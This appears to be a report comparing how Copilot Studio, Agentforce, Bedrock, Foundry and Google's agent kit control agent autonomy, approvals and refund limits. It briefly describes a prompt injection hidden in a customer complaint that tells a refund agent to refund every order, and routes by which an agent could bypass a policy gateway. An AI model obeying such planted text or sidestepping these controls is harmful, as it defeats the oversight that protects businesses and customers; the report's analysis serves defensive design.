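Microsoft is also making the Copilot assistant that employees use individually more proactive. Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, announced several additions to it at the same conference, including one called Autopilot. Moore distinguishes this newer Copilot, which works for one person, from Copilot Studio agents, which belong to the organisation. As the personal kind spreads, a company's IT staff will have to decide how much autonomy to allow in both.

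### The refund agent in Copilot Studio

Suppose an employee on the shop's customer service team builds the refund agent in Copilot Studio, and the administrator has kept the default settings. The employee chooses the trigger, and sets the agent to start when an email arrives. A careful employee would limit the trigger to emails sent to the complaints address, so that a supplier's invoice doesn't start a refund.

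The maker also gives the agent its two tools, order lookup and refunds. An administrator could have blocked the refund tool by leaving the payment system off a list of approved connectors. Without that block, the model decides when to use the tool, based on its instructions.

Under the older rule, the agent uses its maker's credentials for both tools. If a customer service employee built the agent and the payment system lets that employee refund up to $200, the agent has the same limit. As with HubSpot's automated runs, an identical agent built by the finance manager could have a much higher limit. If the agent had its own account, the shop could set a limit to suit the task.

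The maker can require approval by building a sequence that sends each refund to a colleague or, if the shop has the new switch, by turning it on for the refund tool. Either would make this an L4 agent, and with neither it runs at L5. When the switch is on, approval requests appear in the channel where people use the agent, such as Teams. If a colleague who sees a request there approves the tool for the session, later refunds in that session could go through without further approval.

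Microsoft's guidance on triggers deals with running time mainly through usage quotas and billing. Each email that starts the agent counts towards the shop's usage, and a trigger that fires every ten minutes would add 144 messages a day. If triggers fire too often, Microsoft may slow the service. Like HubSpot's run limits, these quotas mainly control volume and cost.

The maker can stop the agent by deleting its trigger. An administrator can immediately block the whole agent with a control Microsoft introduced to stop harmful agents from acting. Copilot Studio's activity page records each trigger and the agent's response step by step, so either person could trace a wrong refund to the email that caused it. But the refund may already have been paid by the time someone reads the page.

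## Salesforce Agentforce: a platform that moved toward fixed scripts

Salesforce sells software for managing customer records, sales and support, and Agentforce is its agent builder. In the original version, a language model made almost every decision while an agent worked. A new version, generally available since February 2026, lets people building agents put some of those decisions into fixed code. Since July, they have had to use it for any new agent.

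### How an Agentforce agent works

Salesforce's *Agent Actions ISV Guide* (2024) describes the original design. An action is a single task, such as looking up an order. It runs a piece of code, a prewritten prompt or a flow, which is Salesforce's name for an automated sequence of steps. A topic groups the actions for one kind of job and adds written instructions for using them. Salesforce renamed topics "subagents" in April 2026, according to its *Agentforce Technical Release Readiness*.

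When a customer writes about a broken kettle, the software that runs the agent, called the reasoning engine, uses a model to compare the message with each topic's description. If the refund topic fits best, the engine gives the model that topic's instructions and the descriptions of its actions. The model then picks an action or requests missing information, such as the order number. Another model call produces the reply. Salesforce says in a guide for software architects that a simple exchange takes at least three model calls and a task with several steps takes five or more.

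The agent also needs an account. In Salesforce's training exercise *Enforce Business Rules with Variables and Action Filters*, a holiday resort's customer service agent has its own account, which needs permission to create credit records before the agent can issue a credit. When a signed-in employee uses an agent, it generally works with that employee's permissions instead. The shop's refund agent would have its own account, so unlike older unattended agents in Copilot Studio, it wouldn't inherit its maker's access.

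### When the customer gives the approval

Each action has a "Require user confirmation" setting, which Salesforce suggests for actions that change a record. The setting is off by default, according to Salesforce's technical reference page *GenAiFunctionDefinition*.

Under the 2024 guide, changing an action required either broad permission to customise the company's Salesforce system or permission to manage AI agents, plus a permission for that type of agent. Unlike the old builder, the new one doesn't require administrator-level permissions, according to Salesforce's *Enhance Your Agents in the New Agentforce Builder*. More employees may therefore be able to decide whether an action needs confirmation.

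Turning the setting on for the refund agent would do little to protect the shop. According to Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference*, the setting determines whether the customer must confirm before the agent acts. The customer with the broken kettle would almost certainly agree to the refund. Asking could catch a refund for the wrong order, but nobody at the shop would review the refund. Feng and colleagues' scale is based on how involved the agent's user is, so the agent might qualify as L4 even though no employee ever sees a refund.

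Salesforce is stricter in its coding tool, Agentforce Vibes. Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety* explains that automatic approval of changes made through the company's own connected tools is off by default. When it is on, deletions still need approval unless someone changes the setting for a particular tool. A programmer is usually there to answer approval requests.

### Code for rules, a model for conversation

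The new version of Agentforce includes Agent Script, a language for defining what an agent does. *Introducing Hybrid Reasoning with Agent Script* (Winkelmeyer, 2025) gives order refunds as an example of a task that must follow strict, predictable steps. In what Salesforce calls hybrid reasoning, code carries out the steps that must always happen, and a model handles the parts that need judgement or conversation.

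A script mixes lines of logic with prompts for the model. According to Salesforce's *Get Started with Agent Script*, makers can describe a rule, such as free shipping on orders over $100, in a chat, and Agentforce converts it into script. They should still check the result, since a mistake in the conversion would become a fixed rule.

A script can run an action whenever the agent reaches a certain line, or it can offer the action to the model as a tool and let the model decide whether to use it. The maker can also attach a condition to a tool. While the condition is false, the reasoning engine leaves the tool off the list it sends to the model, so a customer can't get the model to use it.

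In the resort exercise, the agent gives its best customers a $500 credit. Without a condition, only the model's judgement would stop the agent from giving a customer five more. The exercise therefore hides the credit tool if the customer has spent less than $25,000 or has already received a credit in that session. Salesforce points out that the record of the credit resets with each session, so a customer could come back and get another. A real resort should check its stored records instead.

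### A $100 limit on refunds

Suppose the shop wants its agent to pay refunds of up to $100 and refer larger ones to an employee. Before Agent Script, the maker would probably have written this rule as an instruction.

| Step | Instructions only | Agent Script |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | The model decides when to do it | Code does it before any refund |
| Compare the refund with $100 | The model applies the written rule | Code compares the numbers |
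| Pay a refund of $100 or less | The model calls the refund tool | The tool becomes available and the model calls it |
| Handle a larger refund | The model should hand over to an employee, but it still has the refund tool | The refund tool stays hidden, and the model can hand over to an employee |
| Write to the customer | The model | The model |

The maker can still get the script wrong. In Salesforce's bank transfer example, numbers start at zero. If a refund amount also started at zero, a condition that only requires the refund to be $100 or less would be true before the agent had looked up the order. The bank example avoids this problem with a separate yes-or-no variable that starts at "no" and changes to "yes" only after every check has passed. Salesforce warns makers never to let the model set such a variable.

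The script also has to pass the checked amount to the refund tool. If the maker leaves a required input blank, the model tries to fill it in, so code could approve a refund of $40 and the model could then enter $400. A customer might also split a $150 claim in two, just as the bank agent suggests splitting a transfer that exceeds its limit. The shop would therefore need to check the total refunded on each order.

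Code can also repeat an action. One block of an Agentforce script runs again after every tool call and every new message, so code placed there could issue the same refund several times. Salesforce advises makers to keep actions that change records out of that block unless repetition is acceptable. The model can also repeat a refund if the refund tool remains available after the first one, so the script has to hide the tool once the agent has issued the refund.

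The handover to an employee is less certain than the limit. The *Agent Script Reference* describes the handover as a tool for the model to use. A correct script can guarantee that the agent won't pay $150 by itself, but the model might still fail to connect the customer with an employee who can pay it.

### Why Salesforce changed the design

In October 2025, Mui, who led the engineering work, wrote in *Agentforce's Agent Graph* that Salesforce's most sophisticated customers were struggling with agents that lost track of their goals. He gave the example of a home builder's agent that is helping someone complete a form and may forget the form if the person asks about the weather in Austin. He also described companies endlessly rewording their instructions in the hope of consistent behaviour, which he called "doom-prompting".

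The same month, Salesforce's Xu made a similar point in Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* (2025). Some customers had gone straight to the big model companies and quickly got an agent working. But Xu argued that these customers couldn't use the agent at scale if it didn't first verify a person's identity and follow the company's procedures. This was partly a sales pitch, since Salesforce competes with the model companies for customers.

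In December, The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes worked better when it relied less on language models. Wallstreetcn's *"Illusions" affect "reliability"!* (2025) summarises the report. Sanjna Parulekar, a senior marketing executive, said that confidence in the models had been higher a year earlier. Agentforce's chief technology officer, Muralidhar Krishnaprasad, said that models start to omit instructions when given more than eight.

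The report's main example was Vivint, a home security company with 2.5 million customers. Vivint had instructed its agent to send a satisfaction survey after every conversation, but the agent sometimes didn't, for unexplained reasons. Vivint and Salesforce added a fixed trigger to send the survey every time. A missing survey does little harm, but a refund agent that skipped a step might not check whether the customer had already received the money.

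The example doesn't show how often the agent failed. It may also concern fewer than 2.5 million people, because Salesforce says the agent went live only for "select customers" in June 2025.

The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* reports that a spokesperson denied Salesforce was backtracking on language models and said it was being more intentional about their use. Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* reports a fuller reply from Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of Salesforce's AI business. Thattai praised the models but agreed that their reasoning becomes less consistent as work grows more complex, and said that 90% consistency is not good enough in finance or healthcare. Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up* (2025) calls using fixed steps "a step forward".

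These replies dispute that Salesforce retreated, but they confirm the technical problem. Thattai also said Salesforce had maintained "from the start" that a language model alone isn't enough, but the original product only partly fits that claim. In 2024 a maker could already use a flow to put a fixed sequence inside a single action. But Salesforce's architects write that the earlier Agentforce left the choice of actions to the model and had no way to enforce their order.

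Salesforce also had trouble with its own agents. Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* describes an internal service agent that recommended competitors' software to the company's customers. Salesforce banned the agent from mentioning other companies' products, which made it useless to people who wanted to connect Salesforce to software they already owned. The company then replaced the ban with a general instruction to act in the customer's interest while remaining a Salesforce employee. A fixed rule works well for a numerical limit on refunds, but for product recommendations Salesforce had to return to the model's judgement.

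### Less for the model to decide

Agent Script lets a company reduce what the model decides, but it lowers an agent's autonomy only if the maker also adds a human step, such as the handover above $100. Fixed steps may lead companies to give agents more unsupervised work. Salesforce reports that its customer Datasite rebuilt its service agent in the new builder and raised case deflection from the low 60s to 82%. Deflection usually means the share of requests that never become a case for support staff. This is a vendor's success story with no comparison group, and the rebuild may have changed other things too. Still, it suggests that customers value scripts partly because scripts reduce the need for staff. AWS argues directly for fewer human approvals.

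Salesforce nevertheless changed how much its customers' agents depend on a model's judgement, and it mentions no demand from a model developer in any of its explanations. This is good evidence that a platform can change how agents work on its own initiative. Makers still decide how far to use the new controls and can rely mostly on prompts, although Salesforce's architects recommend code for any rule that code can express, and many practitioners also prefer simple workflows. When Salesforce converts an older agent, the new version can closely mirror the original, so someone has to add the stricter rules afterwards.

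The model developers were partly responsible for the change, because their models dropped instructions and lost track of goals, which gave Salesforce more reason to write Agent Script. But some of the failures came from Salesforce's own software, and a better model would not have fully fixed them. According to Salesforce's architects, the earlier Agentforce kept no lasting record of completed steps, so an agent could lose information or send a customer back to a step they had already finished.

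Salesforce also had a commercial reason to use models less, since each call adds cost and delay. It could have dealt with unreliable models in other ways, such as turning on confirmation by default or building a stronger approval step for employees. How developers trained the models affected how often agents failed, but Salesforce chose how to respond.

Better models could still lead Salesforce to loosen its scripts. The company compares today's agents to interns, who follow a script until they have proved reliable. Salesforce's *What's new in Agentforce* already advertises a Long-Horizon Runtime that lets agents pursue goals for days or weeks and adapt their plans, with human checkpoints. If Salesforce removes those checkpoints as models improve, the models' developers will have indirectly raised the autonomy of its agents.

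### What the adoption figures count

Salesforce's figures show that Agentforce is a large business, but they give little information about how autonomous its agents are. VentureBeat, citing the company's figures, puts annual recurring revenue from Salesforce's agent products at more than $540 million. At the end of 2025 the company said that more than 18,500 organisations had "begun their transformations" with its agents. Morgan describes them as customers "adopting or deploying" Agentforce, while VentureBeat calls them customers that the platform "now serves", up from 12,500 a quarter earlier. A company running a small trial may count the same as one whose agents handle most of its support requests.

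Salesforce's *The Agentic Enterprise Index* provides a more useful measure, based on data from businesses on the company's platform. Escalations to human staff rose from 22% in the first quarter of 2025 to 32% in the second, before Agent Script was available. Salesforce takes this as a sign that agents were getting better at recognising when a person should step in, but harder requests or more frequent failures could also have caused the increase. The sample includes only businesses that used agents every month, so it leaves out any that gave up on them.

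### The Trusted Enterprise AI Harness

In September 2026 Salesforce announced a broader product, the Trusted Enterprise AI Harness. A "harness" is usually the software that runs one agent, but Salesforce uses the word for a set of services for all of a company's agents. It divides the product into six capabilities: context, agency, action, governance, security and models. Trusted Agency combines a model's reasoning with fixed controls, and Trusted Action connects agents to other software and can bring in a person when needed.

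A new AI Control Plane would let a company register its agents, including those from other vendors, and manage their identities, policies, performance and costs. This resembles Microsoft's Agent 365, which companies can already use.

Many of the underlying technologies exist, but Salesforce plans to start releasing the new capabilities and the unified product only in early fiscal 2028. Keenan (2026) explains in *Rohan Kumar's Enterprise Harness Just Became a Product* that this means February 2027 at the earliest. Rohan Kumar, the executive in charge, told reporters that Salesforce still had things to build, especially in Trusted Security and "FinOps" (cost management). Keenan, a paid adviser to Salesforce, counts these as two unbuilt capabilities out of six, although the announcement places cost control in the Control Plane.

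The security work matters most for autonomy because it covers agents' identities, their permissions and their protection while they run. Companies can already restrict an agent through ordinary Salesforce permissions, but anything the new product adds is not yet available.

Those permissions become more important as Salesforce opens its systems to outside agents. In August 2026, Salesforce and Anthropic announced Claudeforce, which lets Claude reason over a company's Salesforce data, according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce aims to be your enterprise AI harness, touts AIforce* (2026). Salesforce warns that when an outside agent connects to its platform, the customer may not control the model or the agent's guardrails and must rely on permissions to limit it. If the shop's $100 limit exists only in its Agentforce script, an outside agent with permission to issue refunds could pay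 $500. To prevent this, the shop would have to enforce the limit in the refund system itself or deny the outside agent access.

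## Amazon Bedrock: approval flags, policy rules and the case for removing human approval

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers several controls on agents with Amazon Bedrock, a service mainly for developers. One of them can enforce a refund limit outside the agent, where neither the model nor the agent's instructions can change it. AWS now argues that with good enough rules, companies can let agents do important work without a person checking each step.

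### Hosting a model and running an agent

In its basic role, Bedrock only hosts models. A company's software sends text to a model such as Claude and receives a reply. The reply may include a request to use a tool, but the company's software controls whether that tool runs, when the model is called again and whether a person is consulted. A company that uses Bedrock this way must build all six settings itself.

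With Bedrock Agents, AWS also runs the loop, and the customer supplies the instructions and actions. AgentCore is a newer, broader set of services. S&P Global (2026) describes it as a runtime and governance layer, generally available since October 2025, that manages agents' identities, tools and stored state and records what they do.

Model developers are also moving into agent platforms. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announces Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, which lets customers build agents that stay within their AWS environment. Through such a product, Anthropic may influence the software that runs the agent as well as the model.

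### Asking before an action

Developers using Bedrock Agents can require confirmation before an agent runs a particular function. AWS's *API agent Function* lists this as an optional field with two values, enabled and disabled. *Bedrock Agentsでユーザー確認機能が追加されたので試してみた* (2024), a developer's test of the feature days after its release, found that it was off by default and that each group of actions needed its own setting. AWS may have changed the default since then.

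AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* presents confirmation as a defence against prompt injection. Suppose a complaint about a kettle contains hidden text telling the agent to refund every order the customer has placed. A confirmation request would reveal the refunds before they were paid, but only if it went to someone other than the person who sent the complaint.

Agentforce has the same weakness, but the shop can get around it more easily in Bedrock. AWS explains that the developer's application receives the function's name and the values the agent would pass to it, and can then show them to a person. The shop could show them to an employee instead of the customer. It could also write code that answers "yes" every time, so the setting would stay on without anyone reviewing the agent's actions.

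A company can instead have the agent hand the action back to it. According to AWS's *Handle fulfillment of the action*, an agent can pass the details to a Lambda function, which is company code that AWS runs, or return them to the company's own systems. The second method is called return of control. For example, a shop's agent might determine that an order calls for a $120 refund and send the request to the shop's software without issuing the refund itself. The software handles the request however the shop has decided and sends back the result so that the agent can continue.

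AWS News' *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* (2025) compares the two methods in an agent that handles requests for paid leave. Confirmation is a yes-or-no question, while return of control lets the employee correct the details first. With return of control, a colleague at the shop could change a mistaken $400 refund to $40 without making the agent start again. The shop's code, not a setting in Bedrock, would also determine whether anyone sees the refund.

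Another default lets agents act without asking for missing information. If a customer leaves out information that an action needs, the agent uses a default value or the model makes one up, according to AWS's *Configure agent to request information from user to increase accuracy*. AWS warns that the agent may then choose the wrong next step. The agent asks the customer for the information only if the developer turns on a setting called "User input". Without it, a customer who forgets to give an order number could set off a refund on the wrong order.

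### A checkpoint between the agent and its tools

AgentCore's policy layer can block an action without human involvement. Amazon's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) introduced it as a set of real-time controls that operate outside the agent's code.

To issue a refund, the model produces a tool call, a structured request containing the tool's name and values such as the order number and the amount. The call goes to a gateway, which compares it with rules written in Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language, and either passes it on to the payment system or refuses it. The gateway checks only the call, not the reasoning that led to it.

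Suppose a rule permits refunds under $500. A call to refund $120 passes, and a call to refund $900 fails, even if the customer has convinced the model that the shop's owner approved it. But the rule can't tell whether a refund is deserved:

| The agent's call | Result | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| $120 for a kettle that arrived broken | Allowed | Nothing |
| $120 for a kettle the customer dropped | Allowed | The shop doesn't owe the money |
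| $120 to the wrong customer | Allowed | The order belongs to someone else |
| $900 for a coffee machine that arrived in pieces | Refused | The customer is entitled to the money |
| $300, then another $300 on the same order | Both allowed | The total is $600 |

A more detailed rule could catch some of these mistakes. For example, the shop could require the payment to go to the account that placed the order. It is harder to write a rule that checks whether the customer dropped the kettle, because the answer may depend on a photograph or on how believable the complaint is, and the gateway can't compare either with a number.

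If no rule matches a call, Cedar refuses it. AWS's sample rule, for example, allows only a user named John to issue refunds. If the shop's agent starts at two in the morning under its own account, the rule doesn't apply to it, and the gateway should refuse even the $120 refund. A missing rule therefore stops work, and whoever has to get the agent working again may write a rule that is too broad.

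A company can also run rules in a log-only mode, which records the calls a rule would have blocked but lets them proceed. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), Frank Dickson of Dickson Research recommends starting this way. It is a sensible way to find rules that would block legitimate refunds, but the $900 refund still goes through until someone turns on enforcement, and the shop learns about it from the log.

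A rule about individual calls also doesn't limit how long an agent runs, so the shop would need a separate limit on time, cost or number of attempts.

The $500 rule, like any cap on a tool, leaves an unattended agent at L5. When the rule blocks the $900 refund, the request goes to an employee only if the shop has built that handover. A policy rule and an approval step can both prevent a bad payment, but only the approval step lets a person decide that an unusual payment is right.

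### How Greenlight checks the rules

AWS announced Greenlight on 1 December 2026, and it is still in preview. It helps companies write rules for agents and checks the rules before they take effect. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. Greenlight starts by denying an agent access to every tool and network destination. The company's team chooses which connections to allow and selects material such as procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. A language model drafts rules from this material, and Greenlight checks them for conflicts and for ways the agent could reach anything outside its approved access. Before accepting a proposed change, the team can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block.

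Greenlight then sends the approved rules to the AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents. Both enforce the rules outside the agent's harness, so the agent can't change them.

The checking uses automated reasoning, which applies mathematical logic to work out what follows from a set of rules and assumptions. Unlike a test, which tries one case at a time, automated reasoning can cover every case the rules describe, including cases nobody thought to test.

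Suppose the shop wants to be sure that its agent never refunds $500 or more on one order, but its only rule is that each refund must be under $500. A solver, a program that searches for logical contradictions, looks for any series of permitted calls that breaks the shop's requirement. It quickly finds the two $300 refunds, which total $600.

The shop then rewrites the rule to permit a refund only if it and all earlier refunds on the order total less than $500. The total starts at zero, and each permitted refund keeps it below $500. This proves, without testing any cases, that no series of permitted refunds can reach $500, whatever the amounts and however many there are.

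According to Dickson, Greenlight adds this kind of check to AgentCore's existing policy layer. Greenlight's solver checks every order in which an agent could call its tools, and its rules can depend on what has already happened during a task. It also looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read customer records and send email could send those records to a stranger.

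The proof is useful because it considers all the scenarios together. A policy can hold in one scenario and fail in another, as the single-refund rule does when a second refund arrives. That rule is a counterexample to the looser account in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026), in which a policy that holds in one scenario can be trusted in any other.

AWS already uses automated reasoning to determine who can reach a customer's resources and whether a storage folder is open to the internet. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust* (2026), Cook describes ten years of proofs about AWS's cryptography, its networking and the interpreter that applies its access policies. This record is good evidence that AWS can build software that applies rules correctly, but weaker evidence that a shop can write the right rules for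 refunds.

### What the proof leaves out

Lichtenberg (2026), in *A ‘Doctor Strange' moment for AI?*, reports that Greenlight promises a mathematical proof that an agent can't break its rules. This promise is narrower than it may sound, because automated reasoning proves a statement relative to a given set of rules, as AWS's *Prove it part 2* explains. *Prove it part 2* also warns that a language model set to give the same answer every time may be wrong every time. A badly chosen rule can likewise give the same wrong result every time.

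Dickson praises AWS for documenting Greenlight's limits in detail, down to how it rounds numbers. The most important assumption is that tools correctly report what they did. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof doesn't cover the mistake. The shop's limit on total refunds works only if the record of earlier refunds is accurate. If an employee refunded $400 by another route and the record doesn't include it, the agent could pay the customer again.

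Greenlight can also use only the information in the rules and the calls, so it can't identify someone as a manager unless a rule or call includes that fact. A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another, so a system that accepts both "A104" and "a-104" for the same order might keep two refund totals. For some questions, Greenlight returns no answer.

An administrator who wants to lock the limit also has to make the gateway the agent's only route to the tool. Greenlight's access check covers the gateway and runtime that the customer names, but it doesn't test whether the agent can reach a different gateway. If the shop gives its agent a password that works directly on the payment system, the agent could pay $900 without breaking any rule that the gateway enforces.

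Greenlight doesn't yet support several agents working together, although AWS plans to add this. If one agent approves claims and another pays them, a proof about the paying agent may provide little assurance that the claim was valid.

The hardest part may be turning a company's intentions into exact rules. Dickson points out that many policies exist only in folders, in the memories of a few long-serving employees, or as exceptions that nobody has written down. Greenlight can show mathematically that a set of rules is consistent, but not that the rules are what the company needs. The model that drafts the rules could also copy an old mistake. If past tool calls show the agent refunding customers without looking up their orders, a rule drafted from those records might allow the agent to keep doing so.

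### The argument against human approval

Wheatley writes that many users feel human review "defeats the purpose of automation", because agents constantly have to wait for people. This is the reporter's account of users' opinions, and it doesn't include a figure for how many hold them. AWS makes a similar pitch in *亚马逊云科技推出Amazon Greenlight 让企业真正信任AI Agent*, promising to keep agents within set boundaries so that companies can confidently let them run by themselves. Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* ("AWS wants to let AI agents off the leash", 2026) reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, explained at the company's annual conference how agents could work without constant human supervision.

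As part of his case, Garman said that an agent with a 0.1% chance of error in each loop has only about a 35% chance of success over 1,000 loops (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*). The correct figure is closer to 37% (0.999 to the power of 1,000). He concluded that nobody would trust such an agent to move money by itself.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that the agent never corrects one, and that a single error ruins the whole task. Those assumptions may suit a long project in which every step builds on the last, but not the shop, where each refund takes perhaps four steps and succeeds or fails separately. At the same error rate, the shop could expect mistakes in about four of every 1,000 refunds.

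Greenlight also would not remove most of the errors in Garman's example. A rule can stop an agent from making a forbidden payment, but the task is still unfinished. If the agent misreads an order number and refunds $120 to the wrong customer, the call may satisfy every rule. Greenlight can make some failures much less harmful, which is valuable, but that does not raise the success rate.

A better argument for replacing some approvals with rules is that people who approve every action start to miss things, as Shashi Bellamkonda of the research firm Infotech points out in CBINEWS's article. A gateway applies the same limit to every refund. If a misleading instruction leads an agent to make a call that breaks a rule, the gateway will block it, while a tired employee might approve it. For any limit the shop can express as a number, the gateway is probably more reliable than a person.

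Bellamkonda also describes a limit of this approach. A finance department can set a maximum refund, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgement with an upset customer. The shop could also limit human approval to some refunds, paying those under $100 automatically, sending those from $100 to $500 to an employee, and blocking anything larger. If it handled 200 refunds a day and only 10 were in the middle group, the employee would have more reason to read each one.

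Dickson's advice is also more cautious than AWS's pitch. He recommends keeping a person involved in any action that can't be undone until the company has good reason to trust the rules. ExxonMobil applies much the same principle by letting an agent only advise on equipment that nobody can retrieve from a well. Dickson adds that customers' plans to use Greenlight don't prove that it works in production. AWS hasn't published results comparing agents that use Greenlight with human-supervised agents, which would be the best test of its argument.

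AWS has commercial reasons to make the case anyway. Garman says a lack of trust commonly keeps customers from putting agents to work, and AWS sells the services those agents would run on. Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Banks on Trust to Drive Business Adoption of AI Agents* (2026) reports that Amazon is betting on stronger safeguards and lower prices to win over businesses while Microsoft and Google close the gap with AWS. The company also sells autonomous agents of its own. Constellation Research's *AWS Summit 2026* (2026) reports that Amazon Quick, the company's productivity tool, is getting agents that run continuously on long projects.

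These motives don't make the product worse. A company that has already decided to run an agent unattended is safer with a gateway than without one. But if a company removes an approval step because of Greenlight, the overall effect on safety depends on whether the rules catch as much as the people did.

### Who writes the rules

AWS can reasonably say that its customers set their agents' autonomy, because they approve the rules and choose which tools to allow. But AWS influences the result by offering the gateway, denying all access by default and choosing how Greenlight drafts and checks rules. This default is stricter than Copilot Studio's settings for triggers and credentials, which leave makers free until an administrator intervenes. However, it protects only companies that choose to use Greenlight, and those companies may already have been careful.

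"The customer" can also mean many people. Bellamkonda expects the security, legal, communications and finance departments to want a say in the rules. Outside consultants may also be involved. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, reports that Garman told firms selling and installing AWS's products that customers "need your help" with these tools. A small business might accept its consultant's usual limits, much as it might accept a platform's default.

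LoanLogics, which sells technology for auditing mortgages, plans to use Greenlight to check that its agents follow thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks. It also wants a record of why each decision was made. This use is promising because the policies are already written down. Delta Air Lines likewise plans to check that its agents follow its own policies.

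The person who sets up a company's rules may be a developer with no authority over refunds. Greenlight works inside coding agents such as Amazon's Kiro, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, where a developer can type "govern my agent" and get suggested rules without understanding automated reasoning. That makes the tool easier to adopt, but the developer could approve a $500 limit that the finance manager has never seen. Dickson suggests that every rule should have a named owner, as companies do with firewall rules, which would help prevent this.

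After deployment, Greenlight can analyze records of the agent's activity and propose rule changes for the team to review. AWS expects agents to need less human help as the rules improve. People would then spend more of their time approving rules instead of individual refunds. Each rule approval matters much more, because a careless one could affect every later refund. A team that receives many proposed changes may also become as inattentive as an employee who receives many refund requests.

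The model's developer does not control the $500 limit, and the shop could switch to another developer's model without changing it. But if the shop removes its approval step, the gateway will allow a $120 refund whether or not the kettle was broken, and the model alone will judge whether to believe the customer. The developer's training then affects every decision below the limit, including many that an employee used to make.

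## Microsoft Foundry and Google's agent platform: settings written in code

A model developer can influence agents that run on models it didn't train, by designing the interface that software uses to call those models. Microsoft's agent service for programmers follows an interface that OpenAI designed, including a default that makes agents ask before they use some tools. Google trains models, hosts them and sells tools for building agents, so its service helps show which of these roles gives a company influence over agents' autonomy.

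### Two services for programmers

Both services have changed their names. Microsoft's was called Azure AI Studio in 2023 and Azure AI Foundry in 2024, and has been Microsoft Foundry since November 2025, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). Google made Vertex AI and Agent Builder part of its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in April 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The similarly named Gemini Enterprise is a separate product in which office staff use agents.

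In Copilot Studio, a maker finds most settings on a screen, while a programmer using Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) writes them into the agent's code. Foundry allows both. Microsoft describes prompt agents, which people can set up in a web portal without code, and workflow agents, which follow a sequence of steps that can include one done by a person. A hosted agent is the customer's own program running on Microsoft's servers.

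An administrator may find it harder to spot a risky setting in code than in a console. But programmers often review each other's changes before release, whereas nobody reviewed the help-desk agent in Microsoft's list of mistakes.

### Approval for outside tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which linked the help-desk agent to its database, can also connect agents to outside services. A payment company could run an MCP server, a program that offers a refund tool to its customers' agents. The server first lists its tools and what they do. When the model picks the refund tool and fills in the order number and amount, Foundry passes the call to the server and returns the result to the model.

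A field called "require_approval" determines whether the call has to wait for approval. According to Microsoft's *Connect agents to Model Context Protocol servers*, a programmer can set it to "always" or "never", or list particular tools under either. If the programmer leaves the field out, every call needs approval.

Suppose the agent tries to refund $120. Foundry sends the shop's program a request containing the tool's name and input values. The program replies yes or no, and the agent continues. If the programmer doesn't write the code that replies, the agent will never pay a refund.

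This default is stricter than those in Agentforce and Bedrock, where confirmation is off until someone turns it on. But the shop's program can still answer without consulting anyone, as in Bedrock. One of Microsoft's sample programs asks whoever is at the keyboard, and Microsoft tells programmers in a comment there to build their own approval screen and policy for real use. Another sample refuses calls to any server it doesn't recognise.

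Foundry is less strict about which tools an agent gets. Unless the programmer lists the allowed tools, the agent can use every tool on the server, possibly including one that cancels orders. Microsoft recommends making such a list and requiring approval for tools that change data.

The default also doesn't cover functions that the shop's own programmers write. In Microsoft's tutorial for its Agent Framework, a toolkit for programming agents, the programmer marks each function that needs approval. The $120 refund would wait for approval if the tool came from the payment company's MCP server, but it would presumably go through without approval if the shop's programmer had written the tool and hadn't marked it.

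### A default inherited from OpenAI

Microsoft's *Foundry Agent Service is GA* (2026) states that Foundry's agent service is built on OpenAI's Responses API, the interface through which programs call OpenAI's models. OpenAI's guide to that interface describes the same approval field, requests and replies, and default. Microsoft's reference documents call the tool's format "OpenAI.MCPTool".

Foundry also runs models from DeepSeek, xAI and Meta on this service. If the shop builds its agent on a DeepSeek model and the programmer leaves out the field, the default that OpenAI chose for its own customers should still make refunds through an MCP server wait for approval.

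Microsoft chose to adopt OpenAI's interface and could have changed the default, but it had a good reason not to. It promises that customers can move an agent built on that interface to Foundry with few code changes. If Foundry had a looser default, an agent that used to ask for approval might stop asking after the move, without anyone intending it.

OpenAI presents approval mainly as a way to control what data a company shares with a server, which helps explain why the default requires approval even for a tool that only looks up orders. OpenAI suggests that programmers can skip approval once they trust a server, which makes the agent faster. But a trustworthy payment company will still carry out a refund that the model issued by mistake, so trust in the server is a poor reason to stop checking the agent's decisions.

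Sample code may also lead programmers to override the default. OpenAI's first example sets the field to "never" because it only searches public documentation. The guide recommends approvals for sensitive data, but its example for reading a person's Google Calendar also uses "never". Microsoft's samples in four programming languages use "always", while its sample for sending requests directly over the web uses "never". A programmer who copies one of the "never" samples and substitutes the payment server's address turns off approval, perhaps without noticing. Neither guide gives figures for how many programmers keep the default, so its effect on working agents is unknown.

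### Google's confirmation setting

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) leaves approval off unless the programmer turns it on. According to *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools*, a programmer can make a tool pause for approval by setting "require_confirmation" to true. The feature is still experimental.

One example is a reimbursement tool that needs confirmation for amounts above $1,000. The programmer attaches a short function that compares the amount with the limit, and ADK pauses the tool if the amount is larger. The shop could use the same code with a limit of $100. Seroter (2026), in *How to force your custom agent to stop and seek human approval*, tried the feature and warned that written instructions to stop for a person don't guarantee that an agent will stop.

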